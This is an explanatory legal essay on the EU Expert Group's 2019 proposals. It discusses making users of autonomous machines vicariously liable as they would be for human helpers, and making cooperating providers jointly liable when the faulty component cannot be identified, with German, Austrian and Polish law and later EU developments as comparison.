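# The EU Expert Group's 2019 proposals on vicarious liability and multiple tortfeasors for autonomous technology

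## The 2019 report and the liability rules it starts from

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, advises the European Commission on who should pay when artificial intelligence (AI) or another new digital technology injures people or damages their property. It makes 34 numbered recommendations, called key findings. Nearly all of them concern tort law, the branch of private law under which a person can claim compensation for harm from someone with whom she has no contract. A person legally liable for such harm is a tortfeasor.

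Five findings deal with situations that older tort rules fit badly, where a machine does work that a person used to do or several companies supply the parts of one system. Under findings 18 and 19, a business that uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper would be liable for it as it would be for the helper. Findings 29 and 30 would let a victim claim her whole loss from any one of several cooperating providers if she can show that something in their joint system failed but cannot show which part. Finding 31 covers how the liable parties divide the cost.

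### Who wrote it, and what force it has

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on liability for robots and AI. The Commission set up an independent expert group in March 2018. One of its two formations dealt with the EU's existing directive on defective products, and the other, the New Technologies Formation, wrote the 2019 report. Three Commission departments managed the New Technologies Formation, according to CLEPA's notice *The European Commission has launched a call for experts*. The formation's 16 members, from eleven European countries, met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. They compared national laws and worked with technical experts on cases involving self-driving cars, smart homes, blockchain, healthcare applications, drones, and algorithmic decisions in finance and elsewhere. The report came out on 21 November 2019, according to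 Inside Privacy.

The Commission had asked the experts whether existing liability rules suited the new technologies and gave investors enough stability and users enough trust for the technologies to spread. It confined their recommendations to liability outside contract and told them to leave safety rules and technical standards aside. The limit to non-contractual liability matters in practice because a victim may also have a contract, as a homeowner may with the installer of a failed alarm system or a patient with her clinic. Some countries let such a victim rely on both contract and tort, while others, including France, do not.

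The findings are not law, and the report carries a disclaimer that it reflects only its authors' views. According to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Commission official Dirk Staudenmayer told the Parliament's legal affairs committee in January 2020 that the report was not the Commission's official line.

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive with an aim close to the group's own: to give people harmed by AI protection comparable to that of people harmed by other technologies. It would have lowered the evidence that claimants need, let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The notice of the proposal's withdrawal appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European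 Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Commissioner Jozef Síkela later attributed the withdrawal to reluctance among national governments, as Soares reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026). The Parliament's internal market committee had also thought the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's file *AI liability directive*. The Parliament was still split in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members demanded new liability rules and the centre-right answered that the AI Act, the EU's main regulation on AI, was enough, as Stanciuc described in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

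A new directive on defective products did become law, replacing one from 1985. The European Parliament's summary *Liability for defective products* explains that the EU's lawmakers adapted it to products with digital features. The directive treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date brought forward by one day in the Official Journal's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). It governs producers and certain other businesses in the supply chain. National law still mostly determines whether a hospital or a shop is liable for a machine that it merely uses.

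### Fault, strict and vicarious liability

National tort laws differ a good deal, but most share three grounds on which a court can order someone to pay.

Fault liability depends on the defendant's intent or negligence. For example, if a cyclist reading a message on his phone rides into a pedestrian, the pedestrian ordinarily has to show how a careful cyclist would have behaved, that he failed to meet that standard, and that his failure caused her injury.

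Strict liability attaches to a risk or a defect, whether or not the defendant was at fault. From the nineteenth century onwards, legislators introduced it for trains, motor vehicles, power lines and other things they wanted to permit even though some danger would always remain. If a car's brakes fail without warning and the car hits a pedestrian, its keeper is liable under German law even if he serviced it faultlessly. The usual justification is that he benefits from the car and controls the risk. Many strict liability statutes cap the compensation in return, partly to keep the risk insurable. Producers are also strictly liable for harm caused by defects in their products.

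Vicarious liability makes one person, the principal, liable for harm done by another who works for them, the auxiliary. For example, if a removal firm's employee drops a wardrobe on a neighbour's bicycle, the neighbour can claim compensation from the firm. National laws differ on when the principal can avoid liability, for instance by showing that they chose the employee carefully.

### When two people are liable for the same harm

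Suppose Anna digs a trench in a pavement and leaves it without a barrier, and Ben, who works for himself, disconnects the lamp above it. A pedestrian falls in and suffers a €10,000 loss. A court finds both liable and assigns 70% of the responsibility to Anna and 30% to Ben.

Under joint and several liability, also called solidary liability, Anna and Ben each owe the pedestrian the full €10,000, though she can collect it only once. She may well claim it from Ben because he is insured. Ben can then claim Anna's €7,000 share from her. A claim by a tortfeasor who has paid the victim against the others who are liable is called recourse, or redress. Under several liability, each owes only their own share, so the pedestrian must collect €7,000 from Anna and €3,000 from Ben.

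If Anna is bankrupt, the pedestrian loses €7,000 under several liability, whereas under joint and several liability the pedestrian recovers everything and Ben is left with a worthless claim against Anna. European countries generally put this risk of insolvency on the tortfeasors. *Solidary Obligations*, an entry in Max-EuP 2012, an encyclopedia of European private law, describes solidary (joint and several) liability as the law in all European jurisdictions for people who cause the same damage, even if they acted independently. Recourse between the tortfeasors, however, is normally several.

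### Why the group thought victims could lose out

The experts concluded that existing law gave victims of new technologies at least basic protection in every member state. But they worried that some people would go without compensation because of features of the technology that had little to do with the merits of their case.

One is complexity. A self-driving car depends on its own hardware and software, on data from other vehicles and the road, and on cloud services, often from different companies. If it hits a tree, the design may have been poor, the car may have received bad data or misread good data, someone may have supplied a faulty update, or the owner may have failed to install a sound one. The victim can easily prove the crash, but it is much harder to prove whose contribution caused it, as she normally must to win compensation. In most civil-law countries the judge must be nearly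 certain, while in common-law countries a probability above 50% is enough. A victim who can't meet the standard gets nothing, even if the defendant was plainly careless.

Opacity makes this worse. The group compared two smoke detectors that fail to sound. In the first, someone can open the casing and see bad wiring. In the second, the fault lies in the firmware, and finding it takes an expert who can analyse the code and how it works with the hardware. Where a system has developed through machine learning, experts may be able to test what it does without being able to explain why. Their fees are an obstacle of their own, because a victim has to decide whether to risk the money before she knows if she will win it back. (The group also saw that digital machines can keep far better records of an accident than older ones could, which is why it wanted producers to build in logging.)

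Autonomy raises a different problem, because even a complete record of events may show no human fault. The developer may have used the best knowledge available at release, and the harmful decision may have come later, after the system learned from new data. The business that ran the system may also have chosen, monitored and maintained it properly.

In finding 3, the experts sorted the resulting failures by what goes wrong for the victim. The loss may not fall on the person who behaved badly, profited from the activity, controlled the risk, or could have avoided or insured it most cheaply. Litigation may cost so much that the victim cannot enforce the right to compensation in practice. Or the victim may receive less than she would have in an equivalent case involving human conduct and conventional technology. This last concern rests on the principle of functional equivalence, which holds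 that a victim should not be worse off because a machine did what a person used to do.

The group's example is a hospital with an AI-based surgical robot. The hospital and its staff take every precaution, but the robot malfunctions unforeseeably and injures a patient. The malfunction is unrelated to the robot's condition when it left the factory. The patient cannot show that the hospital was at fault, and a product liability claim is also doubtful because the 1985 directive ties liability to the product's condition when the producer put it into circulation. If a surgeon employed by the hospital had made a comparable mistake, the patient could have relied on vicarious liability. The hospital benefits from delegating the work in both cases, and the experts found it hard to see why it should be liable only for the surgeon's mistake.

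The comparison between a machine and a human helper is strongest where the machine has taken over a person's job. A hospital is not vicariously liable for its scalpels, and few people would call that a gap in the law, so much depends on when a machine stops being a tool and starts to resemble a helper. Functional equivalence also extends to machines only the liability that already applies to human helpers. In a country where the hospital could have escaped liability for the surgeon, the comparison does not help the patient.

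### The operator, and why the machine itself is not liable

If the machine is treated like a helper, someone has to be treated as its principal. The group calls this person the operator, meaning whoever controls the risk of a technology's operation and benefits from it (finding 10). The experts had argued at length over whether strict liability should lie with the owner or user of a technology or with its producer. One argument for choosing the producer was that most road accidents used to come from human error, but in future most will come from malfunctions, which producers are better placed to prevent. However, the owner still decides when and where to use the car and benefits from it, and producers held liable as operators would pass their insurance costs on to buyers through the price anyway. The experts settled on "operator" because the term lets the answer depend on the facts of each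 technology.

A technology may have more than one operator. The frontend operator is the person who primarily decides on the technology's use and benefits from it, such as the owner of a self-driving car, who decides whether to take it to the shops or on a business trip. The company that continuously updates the car's software and maps and provides its cloud navigation is the backend operator. It also benefits, through fees or the data the car generates. A company that runs a fleet of such cars and also supplies these services is both.

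Under finding 11, if there is more than one operator, strict liability should lie with the one who has more control over the risk. The experts chose control as the test because benefit is so hard to measure. Control can also be hard to compare, and they accepted that legislators should ideally name the liable operator in advance. For highly automated cars, this could be the provider that runs the system and enters the car in a national register. The experts wrote the control test for strict liability and did not repeat it in finding 18, under which the operator is liable for the machine as for a human helper.

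The experts saw no need to give machines legal personality so that victims could sue them, because even the harm done by a fully autonomous system generally results from risks attributable to a person or company. A machine could pay damages only if someone gave it assets. Those assets would in effect cap the compensation, and victims who were not fully compensated would then have to claim against the people behind the machine.

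### The group's other tools, and the order of a claim

A victim would not have to rely on these findings alone. The group wanted operators to be strictly liable for machines that move about in public and can typically do serious harm, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots. Producers would be strictly liable for defects, including those that arise after sale while the producer still controls the updates. Operators would have to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it, and would be liable for fault if they failed to do so. Courts could also ease the victim's burden of proof, for example where a producer had ignored safety rules or a machine had kept no log. Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, thought the line between high-risk and low-risk applications could create legal uncertainty, and they questioned the group's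 primary reliance on rules of evidence over substantive rules. The criticism about evidence largely does not apply to Finding 18, which would extend a ground of liability to new cases. Finding 18 matters most for machines not covered by operators' strict liability, probably including the surgical robot, since the experts doubted that strict liability suited stationary robots in confined settings.

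Someone hurt by an autonomous machine would first ask whether the business that used it is liable for the machine. If the machine was part of a system from several providers, she would next need to know which of them she can sue without proving whose part failed. Once one of them has paid her, the remaining question is who ultimately bears the cost.

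## Deciding whether the user is liable for the machine as for a human helper

Suppose the patient whom the surgical robot injured sues the hospital. Under findings 18 and 19, a court would have three questions to answer:

1. Did the hospital use the robot as it would otherwise have used a human helper?
2. When would national law make the hospital pay for harm that such a helper did?
3. Did the robot perform below the standard that the law sets for it?

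The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies based its proposals on vicarious liability on the argument that a hospital should not escape liability by delegating a task to a machine instead of an employee. The experts found a distant precedent in Roman law, which treated slaves as property but still made owners liable for wrongs their slaves committed. *AI and Liability* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) makes the point in terms of incentives, asking in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes why anyone would hire human writers, lawyers or doctors if AI were cheaper and also absolved employers of liability for every mistake.

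The experts gave no test for when a machine takes a helper's place. A robotic arm that copies the movements of a surgeon's hand is a tool. If it cuts in the wrong place because her hand slipped, the hospital's liability for the surgeon already covers the case. A robot that plans and makes the incision itself is doing the surgeon's work, and finding 18 would apply. Software that marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist to judge is closer to the arm, since the radiologist still decides. But if she signs off hundreds of machine readings a day and has no time to look at the scans, a court would have to choose whether to go by her formal role as the decision-maker or by what happens in practice.

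### The surgical robot in Austria, Germany and Poland

Finding 18 would leave each country's rules on human helpers as they are. In some countries, the principal is liable whenever the helper was acting under the principal's direction and for the principal's benefit. Others make it much harder for the victim to recover damages. The table shows how four rules that the group cites would apply to its own example of the careful hospital and the unforeseeable malfunction.

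| Rule | When the principal pays for a human helper | The careful hospital and its robot |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, § 1315 of the Civil Code (ABGB) | The helper was unfit for the task, or the principal knew that the helper was dangerous | Probably not liable |
| Germany, § 831 of the Civil Code (BGB) | The helper did harm, and the principal cannot show either careful selection and supervision or that such care would have made no difference | Not liable |
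| Poland, article 429 of the Civil Code | The helper acted unlawfully, unless the principal chose the helper carefully or chose a professional | Not liable |
| Poland, article 430 of the Civil Code | A subordinate was at fault, however careful the principal was | Liable, if the malfunction counts as misconduct |

The group concluded that the hospital "should be liable, in any case". That is hard to reconcile with the German rule. A German hospital that can show it chose and supervised a surgeon with care is not liable under § 831 for the surgeon's mistake. If the law treats the robot the same way, the hospital is not liable on the exact facts the group assumed.

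Perhaps "in any case" meant only that the hospital would be liable on this ground even if no other applied, but that still isn't true in Germany. The experts were more careful when they first introduced the example. They compared the robot with a doctor for whose misconduct the hospital is liable under national rules, which assumes that the country has such rules. Finding 18 also depends on existing rules, since the liability is to "correspond to the otherwise existing vicarious liability regime". The finding is therefore a better guide than the example, although it offers the patient less protection.

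She would still benefit in Germany, because § 831 requires the principal to prove that it took care. In an ordinary fault claim, she would have to show that the hospital had been careless. Under finding 18, she would show that the robot performed badly, and the hospital would then have to produce evidence of how it had selected, tested and monitored the machine.

The Austrian case depends on the meaning of "unfit". Under § 1315, the principal is liable for a dangerous helper only if the principal knew of the danger, but the text contains no such condition for an unfit helper. If it later emerges that the robot's software fails in every patient with a particular anatomy, the patient could argue that the robot was unfit for her operation, even though the hospital could not have known. A single unexplained failure would probably not be enough to show that the robot was unfit.

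In Poland the parties would argue about which article applies. A robot that the hospital owns and directs looks like a subordinate. If an outside company runs the robot as a service, the hospital can argue that it entrusted the operation to a professional, and the patient would have to seek compensation from that company.

Contract law closes part of the gap. Under § 278 of the German Civil Code, a party to a contract is liable for the fault of the people it uses to perform the contract as if the fault were its own, even if it chose them well. Austria has a similar rule in § 1313a of its code. So a German patient with a treatment contract can recover for a surgeon's negligence even where she has no claim under § 831. The experts had this kind of protection in mind when they doubted that surgical robots needed strict liability. But both provisions refer to the fault of persons, so applying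 them to a robot raises the functional equivalence question again, this time in contract law, which lay outside the group's mandate.

Contract also protects a limited circle of people. German and Austrian courts let some outsiders rely on a contract, such as family members or guests of the person who made it, if they are foreseeably close to that person. A stranger can't, so if an autonomous crane on a Munich building site drops a beam on a car parked next door, the car's owner has to rely on § 831 or prove that the builder was at fault.

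### How well the machine has to perform

In many countries the principal is liable only if the helper misbehaved. A robot cannot be careless in the way a surgeon can, so the court needs another way to tell bad performance from bad luck. The experts reached no final conclusion on this, although finding 19 reads as if they had. They found it most convincing to hold the machine to the human standard at first. Once machines prevent harm better than people do, the machine would instead be compared with similar technology on the market that the operator could be expected to use.

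They illustrated this with the surgical robot. If it makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made, it has clearly fallen short. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots on the market would have made, the court has to decide whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, much as it might decide whether the hospital should have bought a better X-ray machine or employed more doctors.

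Once machines outperform humans, a patient who relies on finding 18 therefore has to argue that the hospital chose its system badly. Finding 16 already makes operators liable for choosing a system carelessly, and the group proposed finding 18 to help patients whose hospitals had done nothing wrong.

Breast cancer screening shows how the comparison might go. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The trial did not test autonomous reading. A hypothetical system that read the scans alone might find 76% of cancers and raise no more false alarms than the radiologists. Among 1,000 women with cancer, it would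 find 22 more cases than two radiologists without AI, but 45 fewer than radiologists with AI support.

If the autonomous reader misses a woman's cancer and she sues the hospital, the hospital will argue that the human standard no longer applies, because the machine does better than two radiologists. Her lawyer will point to the 45 extra cancers that radiologists with AI support would have found. That arrangement may not count as "comparable available technology", because it is partly a way of organising staff and takes up radiologists' time that the autonomous reader would save. If it does count, the court has to ask whether this hospital could be expected to use it, and a hospital that had tried and failed to recruit radiologists would have a decent argument that it couldn't. If it doesn't count, the court compares the machine only with other autonomous readers, and a hospital that bought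 the best of them would win even though a better way of screening existed.

These percentages don't show whether the machine misread this scan. Two radiologists would miss 262 of the 1,000 cancers, and not always through carelessness, since some tumours hardly show. But this tumour might have been large enough for any trained radiologist to see, and the machine might have missed it because of an odd pattern in the image. If "outperforms" in finding 19 refers to average performance, the machine has still passed the human standard, and the hospital probably owes nothing as long as it chose its system with care. In the surgical example, however, the experts compared a single cut with the cut a surgeon would have made. If the court does the same with the scan, the machine fell short and the hospital may have to pay. The experts did not say which comparison they meant.

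Comparing case by case fits functional equivalence better. Where an employer is liable for an employee's fault however careful the employer was, an excellent surgeon's record does not cancel her one bad mistake. The experts also thought that machines were safer than people in many fields and that the law should at least not discourage their use. Under case-by-case comparison, a hospital still benefits from a safer machine because it pays for fewer errors. If its surgeons would have made ten compensable errors a year and the robot makes six, the hospital pays for six, even if no surgeon would have made any of them. The worry that this approach punishes the hospital for the machine's strange errors and ignores the harm it prevents is more serious where human errors mostly go unproved. A machine that keeps a full log could then cost the hospital more than the surgeons it replaced, despite making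 fewer mistakes.

The group cited Ryan Abbott's article *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) for the idea of a market benchmark, but the article goes considerably further. Abbott is mainly concerned with suppliers. If a supplier can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, he would make it liable only for negligence instead of strictly, and the court would judge what the machine did rather than its design. He wants to encourage automation wherever it reduces accidents. Once machines are safer than people, he would also hold people to the machine's standard, so a radiologist could be negligent for missing a tumour that a computer would have caught. This approach is consistent, but the victim of a safe machine's rare error would have to prove negligence, which strict liability would not require.

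### Strict liability for a single operator

In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, Bertolini (2025) proposes strict liability for a single operator of high-risk AI, which would avoid both the national differences and the benchmark. The operator is essentially the last business to deal with the victim among those that controlled the system and used it to provide a product or service. The hospital would have to pay the injured patient however careful it had been and however well the robot compared with a surgeon. It could escape liability only for force majeure (an extraordinary outside event) or possibly if the patient had been totally reckless. Bertolini would not cap the compensation.

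The advantage is that the patient knows whom to sue and the lawyers have much less to argue about. The hospital can insure itself, pass the premium on in its prices, and try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A hospital that has paid dozens of patients for the same design defect could combine the claims, whereas one patient with a modest loss could hardly afford to sue a robot maker. Bertolini also thinks that safety regulation and concern for reputation prevent more accidents than liability does, so he wants liability rules to concentrate on compensation. If he is right, Abbott's case for lighter liability is much weaker.

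Bertolini and Episcopo criticized the 2019 report for adding operators to the list of possible defendants without making clear whom the victim should sue first. They also saw no reason to reserve strict liability for machines that move about in public, since a smart-home device can burn down a house with guests inside.

But the single-operator rule has its own difficulties. It requires someone to decide which systems are high-risk, and Bertolini admits that the AI Act's test leaves considerable room for doubt. He would want some body to certify the classification in advance. In Germany, the rule would also reverse the present inequality, since a patient injured by a robot would have a strict claim in tort, while one injured by a surgeon would still face § 831. The rule would therefore depart from functional equivalence, though the disparity may be a reason to reform § 831.

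Missed diagnoses are the hardest cases. A robot that makes a bad cut has plainly caused an injury, but the harm from a missed tumour comes from the disease, and the machine is responsible only if it should have found the tumour. If the hospital had to pay for every miss by the autonomous reader, it would be exposed to 240 claims for every 1,000 women with cancer. The two radiologists miss 262, but the hospital would pay only where somebody could prove carelessness, so it would have a strong financial reason to keep the worse method. A strict rule for diagnostic systems therefore needs a standard for what the system should find, which brings back much of the problem that the experts could not resolve.

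### Courts and lawyers since the report

A court can also avoid the comparison with a helper by treating the machine's output as the company's own act. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to Schneier and Sanders, the court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries for themselves, and called them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". On that reasoning, a company could not excuse itself by showing that it had chosen its helper carefully, because there is no helper. But the case was about published text, and a court might reason differently about an operation. Schneier and Sanders prefer the comparison with a helper. They argue that AI agents, systems that act on their own to complete tasks, should count in law as agents of whoever deploys them. They also argue that if a company had hired people to write the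 summaries, it would be liable for their mistakes.

English law has a related option in the non-delegable duty, which a person still bears after giving the work to someone else. Vicarious liability in England presupposes that somebody else committed a wrong, so it is awkward to apply to a machine without legal personality. If a hospital owes its patient a non-delegable duty, it matters much less whether a surgeon or a robot operated. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed initiative that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce legal statement on AI harms* (2026). The statement covers both vicarious liability and non-delegable duties, as 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published* notes. The taskforce expects existing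 contract and tort law to govern most cases and to be flexible enough for the new ones, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

The legal scholars Gervais and Nay address the objection that only a person can misbehave. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they separate the question of whether a machine is a legal person from the question of who the law attributes its behaviour to. A court can attribute the behaviour without giving the machine any rights or assets. They also propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. These factors might help with a rule like Poland's article 430, which requires the subordinate to be at fault. However, most accidents involve carelessness rather than intent, and the court would still need a benchmark for judging carelessness.

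### What the EU did with the proposal

The EU never legislated on findings 18 and 19. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and certain other losses. For all other AI, it wanted the operator to be presumed at fault. According to Bertolini, an operator could rebut this presumption by showing that it had chosen a suitable system and had monitored and maintained it properly. This is close to the German rule on human helpers, and a careful hospital whose robot was not on the high-risk list would also have escaped liability under Parliament's proposal.

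The Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive was narrower and contained no rule equating machines with human helpers. Its presumption of causation and court orders for evidence were meant to support fault claims, so they would not have helped a patient whose hospital was not at fault. The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. Axel Voss, the German conservative leading the Parliament's work on it, wanted to continue. Bertolini warned that national laws would diverge further without an EU rule, but he thought passing the directive unchanged would be even worse because it would hinder something better. After the formal withdrawal, the Legal Affairs Committee voted on 3 December 2025 not to challenge it.

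In the Parliament's debate of October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", as Stanciuc reports. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the two groups were living on another planet if they wanted more regulation. Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, had been interviewed a few days earlier for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Soares summarises his point as being that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating anyone it harmed.

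Most of this was about the companies that build AI, and hardly any of it concerned users, such as a hospital that uses a robot. The Commission defended itself by pointing to the AI Act and the revised directive on defective products, but neither makes the hospital liable for a robot as it would be for a surgeon. National courts could still impose that liability without waiting for the EU, since the experts thought that vicarious liability could extend to machines by analogy as well as by new legislation.

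## Claiming from several providers when the faulty part is unknown

Burglars break into a house, the smart alarm doesn't alert the police, and the owner loses €90,000. The alarm, made by company A, had been added to B's smart-home system, which runs on D's software platform. The owner's expert traces the failure to one of these three products, but nobody can find out which one. Each is equally likely to have failed, and D is insolvent.

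Alternative causation arises when one of several known candidates caused the harm, but nobody can show which. Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's contribution. Each company can answer that it may well have happened anyway, because another company's part could be to blame. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies described three ways European laws deal with this problem.

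| Rule | What each company owes | What the owner collects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable, since she cannot prove her case against any one company | Nothing | Nothing |
| All are jointly and severally liable | €90,000, payable only once | €90,000 |
| Each is liable in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm | €30,000 | €60,000 |

The majority view is that all the possible tortfeasors are jointly and severally liable. Article 3:103 of the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules written by legal scholars, instead provides for proportional liability. It treats each activity as a cause in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the harm. If nobody can estimate the likelihoods, the possible tortfeasors typically share the loss equally.

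The outcome also depends on how likely each provider is to be responsible. If the evidence showed a 60% probability that A was responsible and 20% each for B and D, A alone would owe the full €90,000 under the common-law standard of proof. Under the stricter standard in most civil-law countries, the owner would still fail to prove her claim against A. Under proportional liability, A would owe €54,000 and the others €18,000 each, and the owner would collect €72,000.

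### The test in findings 29 and 30

Finding 29 would apply joint and several liability to one kind of case, in which the candidates are business partners. It has four elements:

1. Two or more providers cooperate, by contract or in a similar way, to supply different elements.
2. The elements form a commercial and technological unit.
3. The victim shows that at least one element caused the harm in a way that triggers liability.
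4. She cannot show which element it was.

The third element requires her to prove a good deal. If the platform went down in a cyberattack that D could not have prevented, and national law makes D liable only for fault, there is a real chance that nobody is liable for the failure, and finding 29 does not help her. The group's other proposals, such as strict liability for defects in digital products, would make this situation less common.

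Finding 30 lists three factors for deciding whether elements form a unit: joint or coordinated marketing, how much the elements depend on each other technically and work together, and how specific or exclusive their combination is. The experts gave most weight to marketing.

In the experts' burglary example, detailed contracts between A, B and D cover how the components work together and how the companies market them, which meets the marketing factor. The technical factor also supports treating the components as a unit, because A's alarm is part of B's system, which runs on D's platform. The experts did not say how exclusive the combination was. If A's alarm worked equally well with forty rival systems through an open standard, the case for a unit would be weaker, and a court might have to decide whether a "works with" badge on the box amounts to joint marketing.

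C, who installed the system, is not part of the unit. The experts did not explain why, but the contracts link only A, B and D, and C's job was to set up what they supplied. An installer whom B trained and advertised as its partner might count as part of the unit.

The Expert Group normally places E, the network provider, outside the commercial and technological unit. A smart home needs an internet connection, but any provider's will do, and a consumer has no reason to expect special cooperation between E and the other companies. E could belong to the unit if it sold its connection as part of the package and advertised it as especially reliable for this system.

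Leaving C and E out protects them from paying for other companies' failures, but the owner then has to rule them out before she can use finding 29. If C's wiring were a fourth equally likely cause, the probability that the unit failed would be 75%. That is enough proof in a common-law country, but in most civil-law countries she would probably lose. Bertolini and Episcopo's complaint that the group relied too heavily on rules of evidence is therefore stronger here than against finding 18.

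Findings 22 and 26 would also help her. If the system should have recorded whether it was online but did not, finding 22 would let the court presume whatever she needed the record to prove. Finding 26 would let a court ease the burden of proof after weighing several factors, including how likely it is that the cause lay within one sphere. The group's example is a retailer's delivery robot that injures a pedestrian. The robot may have been defective, the retailer may have skipped an update, or an employee may have overloaded it, but a hacker or some teenagers may also have interfered. If the causes attributable to the retailer are together much more likely than the rest, the retailer has to prove that none of them caused the injury. A court could treat A, B and D as one sphere in the same way, though the experts did not say so.

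### Whether a provider should pay for its partners

The group's first argument for finding 29 was functional equivalence. When one identifiable producer made the whole alarm, the owner could sue that producer even if a supplier's component had failed, and she should not be worse off because several companies now share the work. The experts also feared that providers would artificially split their systems into components to obscure the cause of an accident and dilute responsibility. They thought the providers were best placed to control the risks of connecting their products and to agree in advance on who pays for accidents.

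The company that pays may have done nothing wrong. In the burglary, the odds are two to one that A's alarm worked, yet A may have to pay the full €90,000 because it is solvent and easy to sue. The experts acknowledged this problem, and also that proportional liability is fairer to the parties as a whole.

If the same thing happens in 30 houses, each company will have caused about ten of the losses, or about €900,000 in total. Under proportional liability, each company owes €30,000 in each of the 30 cases, which also comes to €900,000, so it pays for roughly the harm it did even though nobody learns who caused which loss. But every owner has to claim from three companies, perhaps in three countries, and loses the share of any company that cannot pay.

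If all three companies are solvent, joint and several liability can produce much the same division once they settle accounts among themselves. The main difference is who loses €30,000 when D cannot pay. A and B chose to do business with D. They can look at its accounts, insist that it buy insurance, or find another platform, whereas the owner may never have heard of D. That is a good reason to protect her at their expense, but it does not apply to E, who has no dealings with D, so the group was right to tie the rule to cooperation.

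The argument is weaker for small companies. A start-up that makes door sensors may have joined a large platform on standard terms, with no say in who else joined. It could owe €90,000 for a failure to which its €40 sensor probably contributed nothing. In practice, the owner would more often sue the large company, which might respond by refusing to work with start-ups that could not pay their share.

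### What a provider can prove in its defence

The experts wrote that A, B and D could each defend themselves by proving that "it was not the commercial and technological unit that caused the malfunctioning". A could do this by showing that E's connection was down at the time. The experts did not say whether A could also escape liability by proving that its own alarm was not faulty.

The wording of finding 29 suggests that a company could escape liability by showing it did not cause the harm, because the finding makes "potential tortfeasors" liable and the company would no longer be one. If A and B both clear themselves, the owner also knows that D was responsible, so the fourth element of the test is missing. Her only claim is then against D, which is insolvent, so she collects nothing.

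That result fits badly with the group's view that the victim should not bear the risk of how the providers organise themselves. Companies could put the riskiest component into a subsidiary with hardly any money and keep good records for the rest. But if proof of a sound component were no defence, A would have to pay for a failure known to be D's. Finding 29 would then work as a guarantee between business partners, although the experts presented it as an answer to uncertainty about the cause, so the more lenient reading is closer to the text.

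Even so, proof that its alarm met its specification should not be enough to clear A. If D changes the format of its messages in an update and A's alarm keeps using the old one, both products work as designed, but no alert reaches the police. If each company could escape liability by showing that its own part was sound, nobody would pay for a kind of failure that the group thought the providers were best placed to prevent. A court could avoid this by requiring A to show that the alarm played no part in the failure, including through its connection to the platform.

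### The surgeon and the robot

Many parties who might be liable are not partners. In another of the group's examples, a surgical robot cuts a patient's artery, either because the surgeon operating it made a mistake or because the robot carried out her movements wrongly. One of the two certainly happened, but the patient cannot show which.

If the hospital is liable for the surgeon's mistakes and the manufacturer for the robot's defects, the patient has two possible defendants. They would not normally form a unit, since the manufacturer sold the hospital a machine and the two do not market anything together. The experts proposed no special rule for this case and noted only that national laws differ widely and that every solution has drawbacks. If a surgeon's mistake and a robot defect were equally likely to have caused a €90,000 injury, the patient could therefore recover nothing in one country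 and the full amount in another. In a country with proportional liability, the hospital and the manufacturer would owe €45,000 each.

The uncertainty would not matter if the hospital were liable for both the surgeon and the robot. But this robot only carries out the surgeon's movements, so finding 18 may not apply to it.

### Joint liability in the Parliament's 2020 resolution

EU legislators have not adopted finding 29. The nearest equivalent for operators is in the resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), in which the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation making all operators of an AI system jointly and severally liable. The experts would have placed strict liability only on the operator with more control over the risk, so a victim could have sued more people under the Parliament's draft. She would not have needed to show that the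 operators marketed anything together.

The European Parliament's draft would have done less for the burgled homeowner. A, which made the alarm, would have counted as an operator only if it also had some control over a risk of the system's operation, for instance by providing continuous support. Product liability law would have governed any backend operator that was also a producer. The owner might have had no claim at all, because the draft excluded operators from its definition of an affected person. It defined a frontend operator as anyone who has some control over a risk of the system's operation and benefits from it, which arguably describes a person who switches on her own alarm. The rule would have been more useful to a pedestrian hit by somebody else's delivery robot, but the Commission never proposed it.

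### The new directive on defective products

Article 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new directive on defective products, is now the closest law to finding 29. If two or more businesses are liable for the same damage under the directive, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. The 1985 directive had a corresponding rule. Article 12 is much narrower than finding 29 because the victim must first establish that each business is liable, so it does not help an owner who knows only that one of three companies is responsible.

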